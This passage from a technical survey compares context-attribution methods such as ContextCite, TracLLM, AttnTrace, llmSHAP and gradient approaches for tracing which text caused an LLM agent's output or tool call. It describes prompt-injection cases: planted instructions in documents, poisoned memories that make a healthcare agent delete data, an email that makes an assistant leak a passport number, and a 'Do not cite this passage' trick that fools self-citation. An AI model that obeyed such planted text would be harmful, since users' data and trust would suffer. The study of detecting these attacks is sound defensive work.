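| Model | Dataset | Top-1 drop: ContextCite | Top-1 drop: AttriBoT | LDS: ContextCite | LDS: AttriBoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TyDi QA | 64.2 | 38.9 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
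| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 41.7 | 23.3 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | CNN DailyMail | 52.8 | 52.5 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | TyDi QA | 61.7 | 99.8 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 45.2 | 92.2 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | CNN DailyMail | 51.9 | 104.9 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | TyDi QA | 40.9 | 41.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA | 26.5 | 27.0 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | CNN DailyMail | 55.9 | 64.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

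ContextCite had the highest LDS of the four methods in all nine rows. But on the Qwen models, removing AttriBoT's top component always had a larger effect than removing ContextCite's, and on Qwen3-8B the difference was large. One likely reason is that LDS uses contexts with about half the components removed, like those ContextCite samples, while the top-1 drop removes one component from the full context. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite had the larger top-1 drop. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on this measure, so AttriBoT's shortcuts probably made it less accurate there.

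Comparisons of ContextCite with SHAP also conflict. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite identified more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few deletions. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* reports that SHAP did better for Qwen2.5-7B. In one of its tests, removing the three segments SHAP ranked highest lowered the average log-likelihood by 0.88, compared with 0.80 for ContextCite's top three and 0.11 for random segments. Both methods find text that matters, but which does better seems to depend on the model, the data and the number of samples.

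All these figures concern answers and summaries, not actions, although other researchers have since tried ContextCite on recorded agent runs.

### Judging deletions by deletions

Both measures delete text and record the change in the response's probability, which is also how ContextCite produces its scores. LDS draws its subsets in the same way as step 2, so it amounts to testing a regression on new data from the same source. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use deletions both to train a method that needs less computation and to evaluate it, and they call a ContextCite-style surrogate with enough samples "an oracle of sorts". *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* objects that such tests favour methods built on the same operation.

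A high score on these measures shows that a method predicts the effects of deleting passages, which is useful to someone who wants to know what would happen without a certain email. The score doesn't show how the model processed the email, or whether deletion is a fair comparison. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John, so it adds a false statement as well as removing a true one. A fluent replacement might avoid this, but the scores would then measure how well the method predicts the effects of replacing passages instead of deleting them.

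LDS can also overstate how well scores predict the effects of deletions, because it compares only ranks. When either of two emails suffices for the call, scores of 0.45 each rank the four possible inboxes correctly, with the full inbox first, the two single-email inboxes tied and the empty one last. The LDS is a perfect 1, although the scores don't show that deleting one email does almost nothing. (When the call needs both emails, the same scores get an LDS of 0.82.) Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to check the LDS on a few random held-out deletions before trusting a result, but that check would miss this problem when emails are redundant. Removing the top-ranked email from the full inbox would be more informative, since the probability of the call would hardly fall.

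*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* proposes counting correct answers instead of using probabilities. Its measure combines the accuracy a model regains when given only the top passages with the accuracy it loses when they are removed. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, TracLLM came first in seven of nine settings. With Qwen3-32B and only the top passage, TracLLM scored 0.46 and ContextCite scored 0.20. The table above uses different questions, which may explain part of the change in ranking. The new measure still relies on removing passages, so it changes the recorded outcome but not the intervention.

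Tests with planted causes provide more independent evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted prompt injections into Wikipedia articles and other texts and checked whether ContextCite ranked them first. With 20 handwritten injections against Phi-3-mini, ContextCite ranked the injection first in 90% of cases and in the top three in all of them. In a small set of attacks using computer-optimised strings to make the same model refuse a request, it ranked the string first in 85% of cases. With another type of optimised attack, against Llama-3-8B, it ranked the injection first in 90 of 91 successful attacks.

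One of ContextCite's apparent misses may have been correct. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York State, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when the researchers removed the planted string. But a single injected sentence is generally the easiest kind of cause for a sparse surrogate to find, and the attacks changed what the model wrote, not which tool it called.

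### Different samples, different scores

Two runs of ContextCite on the same response draw different subsets and so produce different scores. With 32 samples, some sentences are present and absent in nearly the same samples by chance. If one sentence is decisive and 97 are irrelevant, at least one of the 97 will usually have a correlation above 0.4, positive or negative, with the decisive one. The regression may then assign some of the effect to that irrelevant sentence, and on the next run a different one will be correlated with the decisive sentence.

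LIME has had this stability problem from the start. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the variants proposed since 2016, and 20 of the 48 in its main table aim to improve stability. Some estimate how many samples a stable result needs. Others add prior expectations about the weights, or tune how strongly the fit favours inputs close to the original. Using more samples takes more computation, and prior expectations can make runs agree by pulling their weights towards the same values, even if those values are wrong.

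The review doesn't establish which remedy works best. Knab and colleagues found that about half the variants had no public code, that many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME, and that papers used evaluation measures inconsistently. They list only two variants designed specifically for text. They discuss LLMs mainly as a possible source of better altered inputs for LIME, rather than as models to explain.

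*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) measured the variation in scores for three LLMs by repeating an analysis with 64 altered prompts ten times. The standard deviation was 0.0046 for GPT-3.5, higher for Claude 2.1, and highest for Llama 3.1 70B. But the test used one prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", which has six words and therefore only 64 subsets of words. Near-perfect repeatability on such a short prompt is weak evidence of repeatability on an agent's context with hundreds of sentences.

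*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, repeats the method with new samples and averages the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. Anyone can run a similar check on a tool call, but for a long context it would be better to compare only the top few components, because most of the others score near zero and their order means nothing. Agreement between runs would show that the sample was large enough for that surrogate, but not that the surrogate was right.

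### Narrowing a long document with a proxy model

Sampling is even harder when the components are single words. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which state's law governs a 6,000-word contract. With a limited number of samples, LIME spreads its scores over thousands of irrelevant words. The paper's method, also called Focus-LIME, has two stages.

The first stage narrows down the text using a proxy model, which is smaller and cheaper than the target model whose answer needs explaining. LIME scores the paragraphs using the proxy's outputs. The researchers keep the highest-scoring ones, split them into smaller units, and repeat the process until little enough text remains. In the second stage, they query the target model, switching only the words in the selected text on and off at random and leaving the rest of the document in place. They then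 fit the usual linear surrogate to the target's outputs to get the final scores.

Liu and colleagues tested this by explaining GPT-4o's and DeepSeek V3's answers to yes/no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They removed between 1 and 100 of the top-ranked words and averaged the fall in the answer's probability. On contracts, Focus-LIME with a Qwen3 proxy scored 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for DeepSeek V3, and on papers it scored 0.29 for both. Plain LIME with 1,000 samples scored 0 throughout, as did explanations based entirely on the proxy, even with 10,000 samples. Focus-LIME did about as well without a proxy (0.49 for GPT-4o on contracts), so using the cheaper model sacrificed little accuracy.

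Plain LIME does better on shorter inputs than the zeros suggest. On film reviews averaging 228 words, narrowing the text improved the same measure by only 11% on average. Liu and colleagues attribute the zeros to too few samples for too many words, but the deletions may also contribute. Removing half the words of a contract damages nearly every clause in every sample, so the target model may never receive the decisive clause intact. Focus-LIME keeps most of the document readable. A comparison with sentence-level deletion, as in ContextCite, would have helped separate these explanations.

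They also compared the top-ranked words with passages that legal experts marked as evidence. A list twice as long as the marked passage contained 91% of the passage's words, and a list 1.5 times as long contained 65%. This comparison measures plausibility, whereas the removal test measures faithfulness in the same circular sense as the top-$k$ drop.

These experiments explain answers rather than tool calls, and two features of the design could produce wrong attributions for a hijacked tool call. First, a passage ruled out by the proxy's scores can't get any credit when the target is tested. If an attacker has optimised an injection against the target, it may have no effect on the proxy and would then be dropped in the first stage. Second, text outside the selected region stays in the context. If the proxy selects only one of two emails with the same instruction, the other can still trigger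 the call, so the selected one will look almost irrelevant.

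## TracLLM, AgentSHAP and llmSHAP: Shapley values on long contexts and random outputs

Unlike leave-one-out, the Shapley value credits both copies of a repeated instruction. But estimating Shapley values takes many evaluations, which is a problem for agents because their contexts can run to hundreds of pages. The definition also assumes that every set of components has one fixed value, but an agent's model usually samples its output at random, so the same set can have different values on different runs.

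### What a long context costs

Suppose a context has 128,000 tokens, split into 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. Each evaluation runs the model on an altered context followed by the recorded call, so the number of tokens the model processes roughly measures the compute used.

Researchers usually estimate Shapley values by Monte Carlo sampling, which averages over a few random orders of the passages instead of every possible order. With 1,000 passages, each order takes 1,000 evaluations of contexts that average half the full length.

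| Method | Evaluations | Average tokens each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 random halves, as in ContextCite | 64 | 64,000 | 4 million |
| Leave-one-out | 1,000 | 127,872 | 128 million |
| Shapley value, 20 random orders | 20,000 | 64,000 | 1.3 billion |

On hardware that processes 10,000 tokens a second, the random halves would take about seven minutes, leave-one-out three and a half hours, and the Shapley estimate a day and a half. These figures slightly understate the relative time for leave-one-out, because a model compares each token with all earlier ones, so long contexts take more computation per token. Measured by the number of token pairs compared, the Shapley estimate takes about 7 times as much computation as leave-one-out, instead of 10 times.

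Caching can reduce the work by storing the model's intermediate results for a stretch of text and reusing them for any other context that begins with the same text. If leave-one-out removes passage 700, only the passages after it need recomputing. Averaged over all the passages removed, this saves about half the tokens. The saving is similar for Shapley sampling if every added passage goes back to its original place. Caching hardly helps ContextCite, because the random halves of the context it tests usually differ within the first passage or two.

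Adding each passage at the end of the text would save far more. Each order would then require reading 128,000 tokens once, and 20 orders about 2.6 million, plus the tokens of the call itself after each addition. But this shuffles the context, so the email assistant might read the inbox contents before the call that fetched them. The scores would then mix the effect of a passage with that of its position.

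Batching runs several altered contexts at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens processed. Long contexts take up so much memory that only a few fit in a batch.

### TracLLM's search

TracLLM (2025) looks for the $K$ most influential passages without scoring every passage separately. Wang and colleagues describe the search in four steps:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than $K$ groups of passages.
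2. Score each group as if it were one component.
3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores and drop the others from the context.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

With 1,000 passages and $K = 5$, the first round scores 8 groups and the next seven rounds score 10 each. Using 20 random orders per round, this takes 1,560 evaluations instead of 20,000. The context also shrinks each round, so the model processes about 26 million tokens in total, a fiftieth of the 1.3 billion above. The rounds must run in sequence because each starts from the groups the previous one kept.

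The measured speedups were smaller because the documents were shorter. On stories averaging 18,409 words, TracLLM took 645 seconds per case on a server with four A100 GPUs, and Shapley sampling with 20 orders took 4,280 seconds. On a single context of 40,000 words, Shapley sampling took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

If an attacker has split an instruction between two passages and an early round drops one, the other can no longer trigger the call and will look irrelevant in every later round. Focus-LIME avoids this risk by leaving the rest of the document in place.

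TracLLM also scores each group by averaging only the largest 20% of its contributions across the sampled orders, rather than all of them. Wang and colleagues argue that most orders are uninformative when texts work together, because a text that completes a chain of reasoning adds a lot only if the other texts in the chain are already present. For the two emails, keeping only the larger contribution gives each a score of 0.85 when either suffices and 0.90 when the call needs both. Averaging all the contributions gives 0.45 in both cases.

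TracLLM runs the search with each of three scores: the probability of the output when the group is the only context, the leave-one-out score, and the modified Shapley value. It doubles the leave-one-out scores to bring them closer to the others, sets a passage's score to zero in any search where it falls outside the top $K$, and gives each passage the highest of its three scores.

### What remains of the Shapley axioms

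Researchers often justify using Shapley values on contexts by pointing out that no other scores meet all four of the Shapley conditions. One condition is that the scores sum to the total, which *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) interprets to mean that no part of the context's value is left unexplained or counted twice.

TracLLM drops this condition. Its modified Shapley values for the two emails sum to 1.70 when either email is enough to trigger the call and 1.80 when the call needs both, although the change to explain is 0.90 in each case. After TracLLM takes the maximum across methods, each email scores 0.90 in the first case and 1.80 in the second, where the score exceeds 1, the largest possible change in probability.

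The modified Shapley value also fails additivity. If an output were the sum of the two cases, email A would add 0.85 when it came first and 0.95 when it came second, so its modified Shapley value would be 0.95. Scoring the two cases separately and adding the results gives 1.75.

The other two conditions partly hold. Interchangeable passages get equal scores if the calculation covers all orders and neither passage falls outside the top $K$. A passage that never changes the output gets zero, but in practice deleting an irrelevant passage shifts the probability slightly up or down. These shifts don't cancel when only the largest are averaged, as they would in an ordinary average. With 20 orders and normally distributed shifts that average zero, an irrelevant passage scores about 1.3 standard deviations above zero.

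This matters to anyone who wants to say that an email accounts for half of a decision, but less to an investigator looking for planted text, since both copies of an instruction should score high. Even exact Shapley values are an imperfect guide for ranking. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) looks for the order of adding components that raises the output fastest. It proves that, with three or more components, two models can have identical Shapley values but different best orders.

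In place of the axioms, Wang and colleagues guarantee that the search keeps every text that caused the output, under four conditions. Either any one of these texts is enough to cause the output or the model needs all of them, the output is all or nothing, the search uses exact Shapley values, and $K$ is at least the number of these texts. A group containing none of them never changes the output, so it scores zero. A group containing at least one changes the output in at least one of the orders in which groups can be added, so its score is positive. At most $K$ groups in any round can have a positive score, so the search keeps them all.

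The guarantee doesn't cover mixed cases, such as when email C triggers the call alone and emails A and B trigger it only together. If A and C are in the same group, that group triggers the call with or without B, and B doesn't trigger it alone, so B scores zero and the search may drop it.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* used a simplified version of TracLLM with only the leave-one-out and single-group scores, and no Shapley values. This version usually came first on the paper's cybersecurity questions, so the search and the maximum across methods may contribute more to TracLLM's results than the Shapley value does.

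### Finding planted texts

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on 100 long documents from each of three datasets. They inserted five copies of an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, cut each document into 100-word passages, and had every method pick five passages. In a second set of tests, attackers had planted up to five false texts among 50 that a search system had retrieved for a question. Both sets of tests used Llama-3.1-8B.

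*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same tests to evaluate a method based on attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. The table gives results for instructions planted in MuSiQue, a set of Wikipedia passages with multi-step questions, and for falsehoods planted in HotpotQA. Precision is the share of a method's picks that contain planted text, and recall is the share of the planted passages that it picked.

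| Method | MuSiQue: precision, recall | Seconds | HotpotQA: precision, recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06, 0.04 | 9 | 0.33, 0.33 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17, 0.13 | 192 | 0.27, 0.27 | 27 |
| Self-citation | 0.22, 0.17 | 2 | 0.68, 0.68 | 1 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68, 0.55 | 456 | 0.75, 0.75 | 146 |
| LIME/ContextCite, 500 samples | 0.72, 0.60 | 411 | 0.74, 0.74 | 170 |
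| Each passage alone | 0.94, 0.77 | 4 | 0.77, 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94, 0.77 | 404 | 0.80, 0.80 | 135 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95, 0.78 | 1,876 | 0.78, 0.78 | 282 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99, 0.81 | 22 | 0.95, 0.95 | 8 |

On MuSiQue, an inserted instruction can span two passages, so there are often more than five passages to find. Even a perfect method would therefore reach a recall only slightly above 0.8.

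Leave-one-out did badly because the planted texts were redundant. Shapley sampling did well once it sampled enough orderings, so TracLLM is faster than Shapley sampling but not more accurate.

On MuSiQue, testing each passage alone took a hundredth of the time TracLLM did and worked as well, because each planted instruction was enough by itself to produce the output. But when only one copy of the instruction was planted, testing passages alone found 84% of the planted passages, averaged over the three datasets, while TracLLM found 93%.

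Trying each passage alone fails when an attack depends on two texts together. In one such attack, one text gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea." and another contained an instruction to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, trying passages alone found 14% of the planted texts, compared with 95% for TracLLM.

Self-citation means asking a model which passages led to the answer. GPT-4o did much better at this than Llama-3.1-8B, and its precision on HotpotQA was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. But when Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts, GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.55.

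On MuSiQue, they also ranked passages by similarity in meaning to the model's answer, without running the model on any altered context. This reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61, about the same as ContextCite with 500 samples. The result casts some doubt on what these tests measure, because the planted instructions contain the wrong answer and a method can find many of them by looking for text that resembles the output. The same could happen with a tool call, because a planted email usually contains the address the agent sends the data to.

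Removing the chosen passages tests their influence more directly. On MuSiQue, with three planted copies per document, removing TracLLM's five picks reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%. In the test closest to a tool call, the researchers planted three poisoned entries among a healthcare agent's 50 memories to make it delete data. In each of five versions of this attack, TracLLM found at least 98% of the poisoned entries. Removing its picks reduced the success rate, which had ranged from 74% to 93%, to at most 7%. These results show that the picks included enough of the planted text for their removal to stop most attacks, but they don't show that the scores ranked the picks correctly.

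AttnTrace scores a passage by the attention it receives from the output's tokens, not by the effect of deleting it. It averages this attention over only the five tokens in the passage that receive the most. Several copies of an instruction share the model's attention, much as they share credit under deletion. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, so that each sample contains fewer copies. For the 1,000-passage context, the model would process about 1.5 million tokens, fewer than with 64 random halves.

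Attention alone is weak evidence of influence, but AttnTrace also passed the removal check. With three copies on MuSiQue, removing the texts it picked lowered the success rate from 77% to 1%. It also matched TracLLM when two planted texts worked together, and it used about a twentieth of the compute on planted instructions.

Closed models don't expose their attention weights, so Wang, Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as a proxy. It found 92% of the planted passages behind GPT-5's wrong answers. In another case, the planted text overlapped less with the output. GPT-4o-mini wrote a glowing review of an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it, and AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the segment containing the instruction first. A proxy can evidently recognise a planted instruction, but its attention shows only which text Llama drew on, not which text the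 closed model used.

### When the model samples its output

All the calculations so far assume that each set of components has a fixed value. That is reasonable when the value is the probability of a recorded call. But if a provider returns only text, an investigator has to run the model on each altered context and record, for example, 1 if it calls `send_email` and 0 if it doesn't. Repeated runs on the same context may give different results.

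*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) works out how random outputs affect three of the Shapley conditions. One condition, that the scores sum to the total, fails. For two emails, A and B, the sum of the scores includes the value of an inbox with only A twice, once with a plus sign as the result of adding A and once with a minus sign as the starting point for adding B. The two terms cancel if they are the same number. If each comes from a fresh run, one may be 1 and the other 0, and since each has a weight of one half, the sum is off by 0.5.

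According to Naudot and colleagues, the other two conditions still hold conditionally. If adding an email never changes a recorded result, the email scores zero, and if two emails always have the same recorded effects, their scores are equal. This is a weak guarantee. Suppose the assistant calls `send_email` half the time whatever the inbox contains. Neither email has any influence, but the recorded results will usually differ by chance, and with one run per evaluation each score has a standard deviation of 0.5.

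llmSHAP proposes running the model once for each set of components, storing the result, and reusing it wherever the formula needs it. All three conditions then hold for the stored results, and ten components need 1,024 runs instead of 10,240. The paper warns that reusing results can make the model look less random than it is.

However, caching doesn't make any single score more accurate. The Shapley formula for one component uses every set exactly once, so the cache has nothing to reuse within that score. In the example, the standard deviation remains 0.5. Caching only makes the errors in different scores offset each other so that the total is correct, and a second analysis with new runs could rank the components very differently.

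Averaging several runs for each set reduces the error. With 25 runs, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Naudot and colleagues note that averaging alone doesn't restore the correct total, because two separate averages for the same set will still differ slightly. Storing each average and reusing it would give both accuracy and a correct total, but would take 25,600 runs for ten components.

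The paper also proposes a sliding window to reduce the number of calls. The method computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring components while keeping all the others in the context, then moves the window along by one component and repeats. Each component's final score is its average across the windows that include it. A window of one is leave-one-out, and a window that covers every component gives the full Shapley value. For 1,000 passages, a window of three takes about 8,000 evaluations of nearly the full context, or 4,000 if the software reuses results for repeated inputs.

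The window breaks two conditions even if the model is deterministic. Suppose the inbox contains A and B, two copies of one instruction, followed by an irrelevant email C. With a window of two, A scores 0.45. B also scores 0.45 in the window it shares with A, but it scores only 0.05 in the window it shares with C, because A is always present there. Its final score is the average, 0.25. The copies therefore get different scores, and the scores sum to 0.70 instead of 0.90. The counterexample in *llmSHAP* omits the components outside the window, which the algorithm keeps, but its conclusion is correct. If the copies were far apart in a long context, no window would cover both, and each would score 0.05, the same score leave-one-out would give.

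*llmSHAP* reports a small experiment in which GPT-4.1-mini guessed a disease from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms. The researchers removed some of the symptoms and measured how similar the new answer was to the original. They then compared each method's scores with uncached Shapley values. The cached scores agreed most consistently, leave-one-out fluctuated, and a window of three fell in between. However, the uncached values also came from random outputs, so agreement with them is only a rough guide to accuracy.

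### AgentSHAP scores the tools on offer

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) computes Shapley values for the tools an agent may use, rather than for parts of its context. It runs the agent on a user's request with different sets of tools and scores each set by how similar in meaning the agent's final response is to its response with all tools available. Horovicz points out that logs record which tools an agent called but not how much each one affected the response.

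The method always tests removing each tool on its own, then samples a fixed proportion of the remaining sets of tools. With 8 tools and a proportion of one half, this takes about 130 runs of the agent instead of 256. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of tools, although Horovicz presents sampling as the way to keep it practical. With 20 tools and the same proportion, the method requires about 524,000 runs.

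Horovicz ran four experiments with GPT-4o-mini and tools from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools:

- For 9 requests with 3 tools, the scores from three repetitions had an average cosine similarity of 0.945, where 1 means the same proportions, and the expected tool always came first.
- Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity of the response by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool.
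- After Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as a music player, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool came first for 6 of 7 requests.
- With 6 tools and requests about arithmetic, share prices and general knowledge, the expected tool came first 86% of the time.

The consistency test was easy because 3 tools have only 8 possible sets, and the sampling rule covers 6 of them. The removal test repeats a measurement already used to compute the scores. The test with irrelevant tools is better evidence, although it is easy to distinguish a music player from a calculator when the request is a sum.

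None of this shows which context led to a call. In the example of the leaked passport number, AgentSHAP could compare final responses with and without `read_inbox` and `send_email`, but it doesn't score the stranger's email. It might even score `send_email` close to zero, because the assistant may give the user the same summary whether or not it also sends the passport number.

### Do most subsets make sense?

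Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, without running an experiment, that SHAP can't meaningfully divide credit among the parts of an agent. Perception, planning, reasoning and tool execution form a pipeline in which each part depends on the others. An agent without perception, for example, has nothing to plan with. Most sets of parts are therefore "either undefined or trivially unsuccessful".

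Whether a set of components has a defined value depends on what the components are. A program may crash without its planning module, but a language model can process any text. Naudot and colleagues note that even an empty prompt is a valid input. A recorded call also has some probability after any context. Some providers' interfaces reject a tool result without the call that produced it, but an investigator can avoid this by treating each call and its result as one component.

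Agents can also run with some of their parts missing, as they did without some of their tools in AgentSHAP's experiments. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five instruction components in an agent's scaffolding, the material that surrounds the model, and computed exact Shapley values. In 183 cases, a component helped more when more of the others were present, but this strong dependence did not prevent the calculation.

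The complaint about trivial failure is more serious, although it concerns what the scores mean, not whether they exist. If a pipeline has four essential parts, 15 of the 16 possible sets of parts fail, and each part gets a Shapley value of 0.25. This division is fair, but it adds no information beyond the fact that all four parts are essential.

A similar problem arises with text. Suppose the stranger's email turns a call to `send_email` from impossible to certain, but only if the context also contains the format template for calls, the tool's description and the user's request. The email scores 0.25 if all four are treated as components, but 1 if the other three stay fixed. Adding essential background to the list of components therefore makes the email look less important, even though removing it would still prevent the call. Keeping the background fixed, as CausalArmor does with the system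 prompt and tool descriptions, avoids this.

Another option is to leave out the orders that make no sense. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026), on valuing an agent's skills, cites a version of the Shapley value that Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern published in 1992, in which each part may enter only after the parts it depends on. This removes the nonsensical sets, but a strict pipeline then has only one possible order, and if the system works only when complete, the last part gets all the credit. The objection therefore matters for the modules of a pipeline, where neither version is very informative, but much less for emails and tool results.

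### *From Features to Actions* tests labels, not context

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that attribution methods can't reliably diagnose failures in agents' runs. Its experiments didn't use SHAP or LIME to score any part of an agent's context, so the finding isn't direct evidence against using either method on tool calls.

They used LIME only on a conventional classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT. On the same task, they measured how stable the attribution scores were when the input changed slightly. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple model based on word counts and 0.61 for a small neural network.

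For agents, they had GPT-5 read the logs of 50 runs on TAU-bench Airline, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and label each run for six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the task's state. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict success or failure from these six labels, and applied SHAP to the regression. The labels for following the user's intent, tracking the state and using tools correctly had the largest average SHAP values, at 0.47, 0.42 and 0.42.

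These scores show which labels helped the regression predict failure across 50 runs, not why the agent made its choices. In the inbox case, such an analysis could show that runs with a label like "departed from the user's intent" tend to fail, but it couldn't trace a failure to the stranger's email, because the regression never receives the emails as input. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are correlational and don't show what caused a particular run to fail.

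The labels were more useful for describing failures. GPT-5 found state-tracking problems in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These percentages match 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Such a label can direct an investigator to a problem in the log, but it doesn't identify the text that caused it.

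Chaduvula and colleagues also write that SHAP or LIME could be informative about a single step if the analysis included the agent's state and the other actions open to it. They did not run that test, which would mean altering the messages, tool results or memory entries before a recorded call and checking how the agent's choice changed.

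## Jacobian Scopes and HETA: gradient methods as a cheaper alternative

Leave-one-out takes 1,000 forward passes for a context of 1,000 passages. A gradient method takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which works back from the output through the layers to compute the gradients for every token at once.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a short prompt, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069. The backward pass was so fast because attribution needs gradients only for the input, not for the model's weights. Memory is a tighter limit than time, because the backward pass reuses intermediate results from every layer and the software has to store them for the whole context. A plain gradient method has run out of memory on recorded agent runs.

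### What a gradient leaves out

A gradient describes how the output responds to a tiny change in an embedding, and the changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any text. Removing a sentence is a much larger change, so the gradient can predict its effect poorly, especially where the output has levelled off.

In an LLM, this happens whenever the model is confident. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores to probabilities. If only two tokens are likely, with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the model gives the first a probability of $p$, then

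$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla (z_1 - z_2)$$

The factor $1-p$ falls from 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 to 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.9999. In the inbox example, the assistant copies the nine digits of the passport number with near certainty, so they add almost nothing to the gradient of the call's log-probability. The booking confirmation may therefore score close to zero, even though deleting it lowers the same log-probability by about 20.7.

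The logit of the recorded token avoids this shrinkage, but a sentence can raise the logit of `send_email` without making the call more likely, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits avoids both problems, and it fits the question of why the assistant sent an email rather than writing a summary. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the difference between the logits of a wrong token and the correct one back to the input. On realistic benchmarks, this was informative for some failures but "not universally applicable".

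Scoring a whole email also requires combining its token scores, and the method used can decide the ranking. Suppose the booking confirmation has 400 tokens that score 0.01 each, and the stranger's message has 25 tokens that score 0.1 each. The sums are 4.0 and 2.5, so the confirmation ranks first only because it is longer. Averaging puts the message first, but if the attacker had hidden the same 25 tokens in a 400-token email whose other tokens scored 0.01 each, the average would be only 0.016. Dividing the sum by the square root of the length is a compromise. It gives 0.2 for the confirmation, 0.5 for the short message and 0.31 for the long one. If the token scores have no sign, as is often the case, none of these methods can distinguish a sentence that prompted the call from a warning against it.

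### Where integrated gradients start

Integrated gradients reduce the levelling-off problem, but their scores depend on the baseline embedding where the path starts, even in a linear model. For example, suppose each token's embedding is a single number and the logit of `send_email` is $2a + 3b$, where $a = 0.8$ is the embedding of "forward" and $b = 0.6$ is the embedding of "passport".

| Baseline for both words | Its embedding | Score of "forward" | Score of "passport" |
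|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Padding token | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Average token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| End-of-text token | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The gradients are 2 and 3 everywhere, so the scores differ only because of the baseline. "Passport" ranks first in the top two rows and second in the others. In the last row it scores zero because its embedding equals the baseline, an outcome Koenen and Wright warn about.

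Researchers disagree about which baseline to use. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-text token and calls it neutral. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that ordinary LLMs never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. That paper's model learned to fill in masked tokens, so its mask token represents missing information.

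A baseline that is familiar from training doesn't always give better scores, though. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared four baselines on a version of RoBERTa, a small model trained to fill in masks and used here to rate sentences and tweets. In tests that removed or kept the highest-scoring words, zero, padding and average embeddings did about equally well, while the mask token did slightly but consistently worse.

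In LLMs that write text, the path itself can distort the scores. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues examined a path from all zeros in Llama-3.2 1B, using a prompt where the decisive clue for the prediction "liberal" was the word "Columbia". Near the zero end, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the first few tokens. LLMs tend to attend heavily to these tokens whatever they contain, an effect called an attention sink. Further along the path, words like "and" often scored highest. Averaging over 20 points obscured "Columbia", which the plain gradient had picked out with about a twentieth of the compute. In an agent's context, the first tokens belong to the system prompt, so the same distortion would shift credit from the emails to the system prompt.

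The problem isn't universal. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer models, found integrated gradients more reliable than the other gradient methods it tried.

### Jacobian Scopes

Before choosing the next token, an LLM computes a list of numbers $y$, its final hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get the logits. The Jacobian $J_t$ records how every number in $y$ responds to every number in the embedding of token $t$. Computing it in full would take thousands of backward passes for a large model. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues instead pick one direction $v$ in the space of hidden states and define the influence of token $t$ as

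$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

This is the largest shift along $v$ that a small change of fixed size to the token's embedding could cause, divided by that size. One backward pass from the number $v^{\top}y$, with $v$ held constant, gives the score for every token. The three scopes differ only in $v$:

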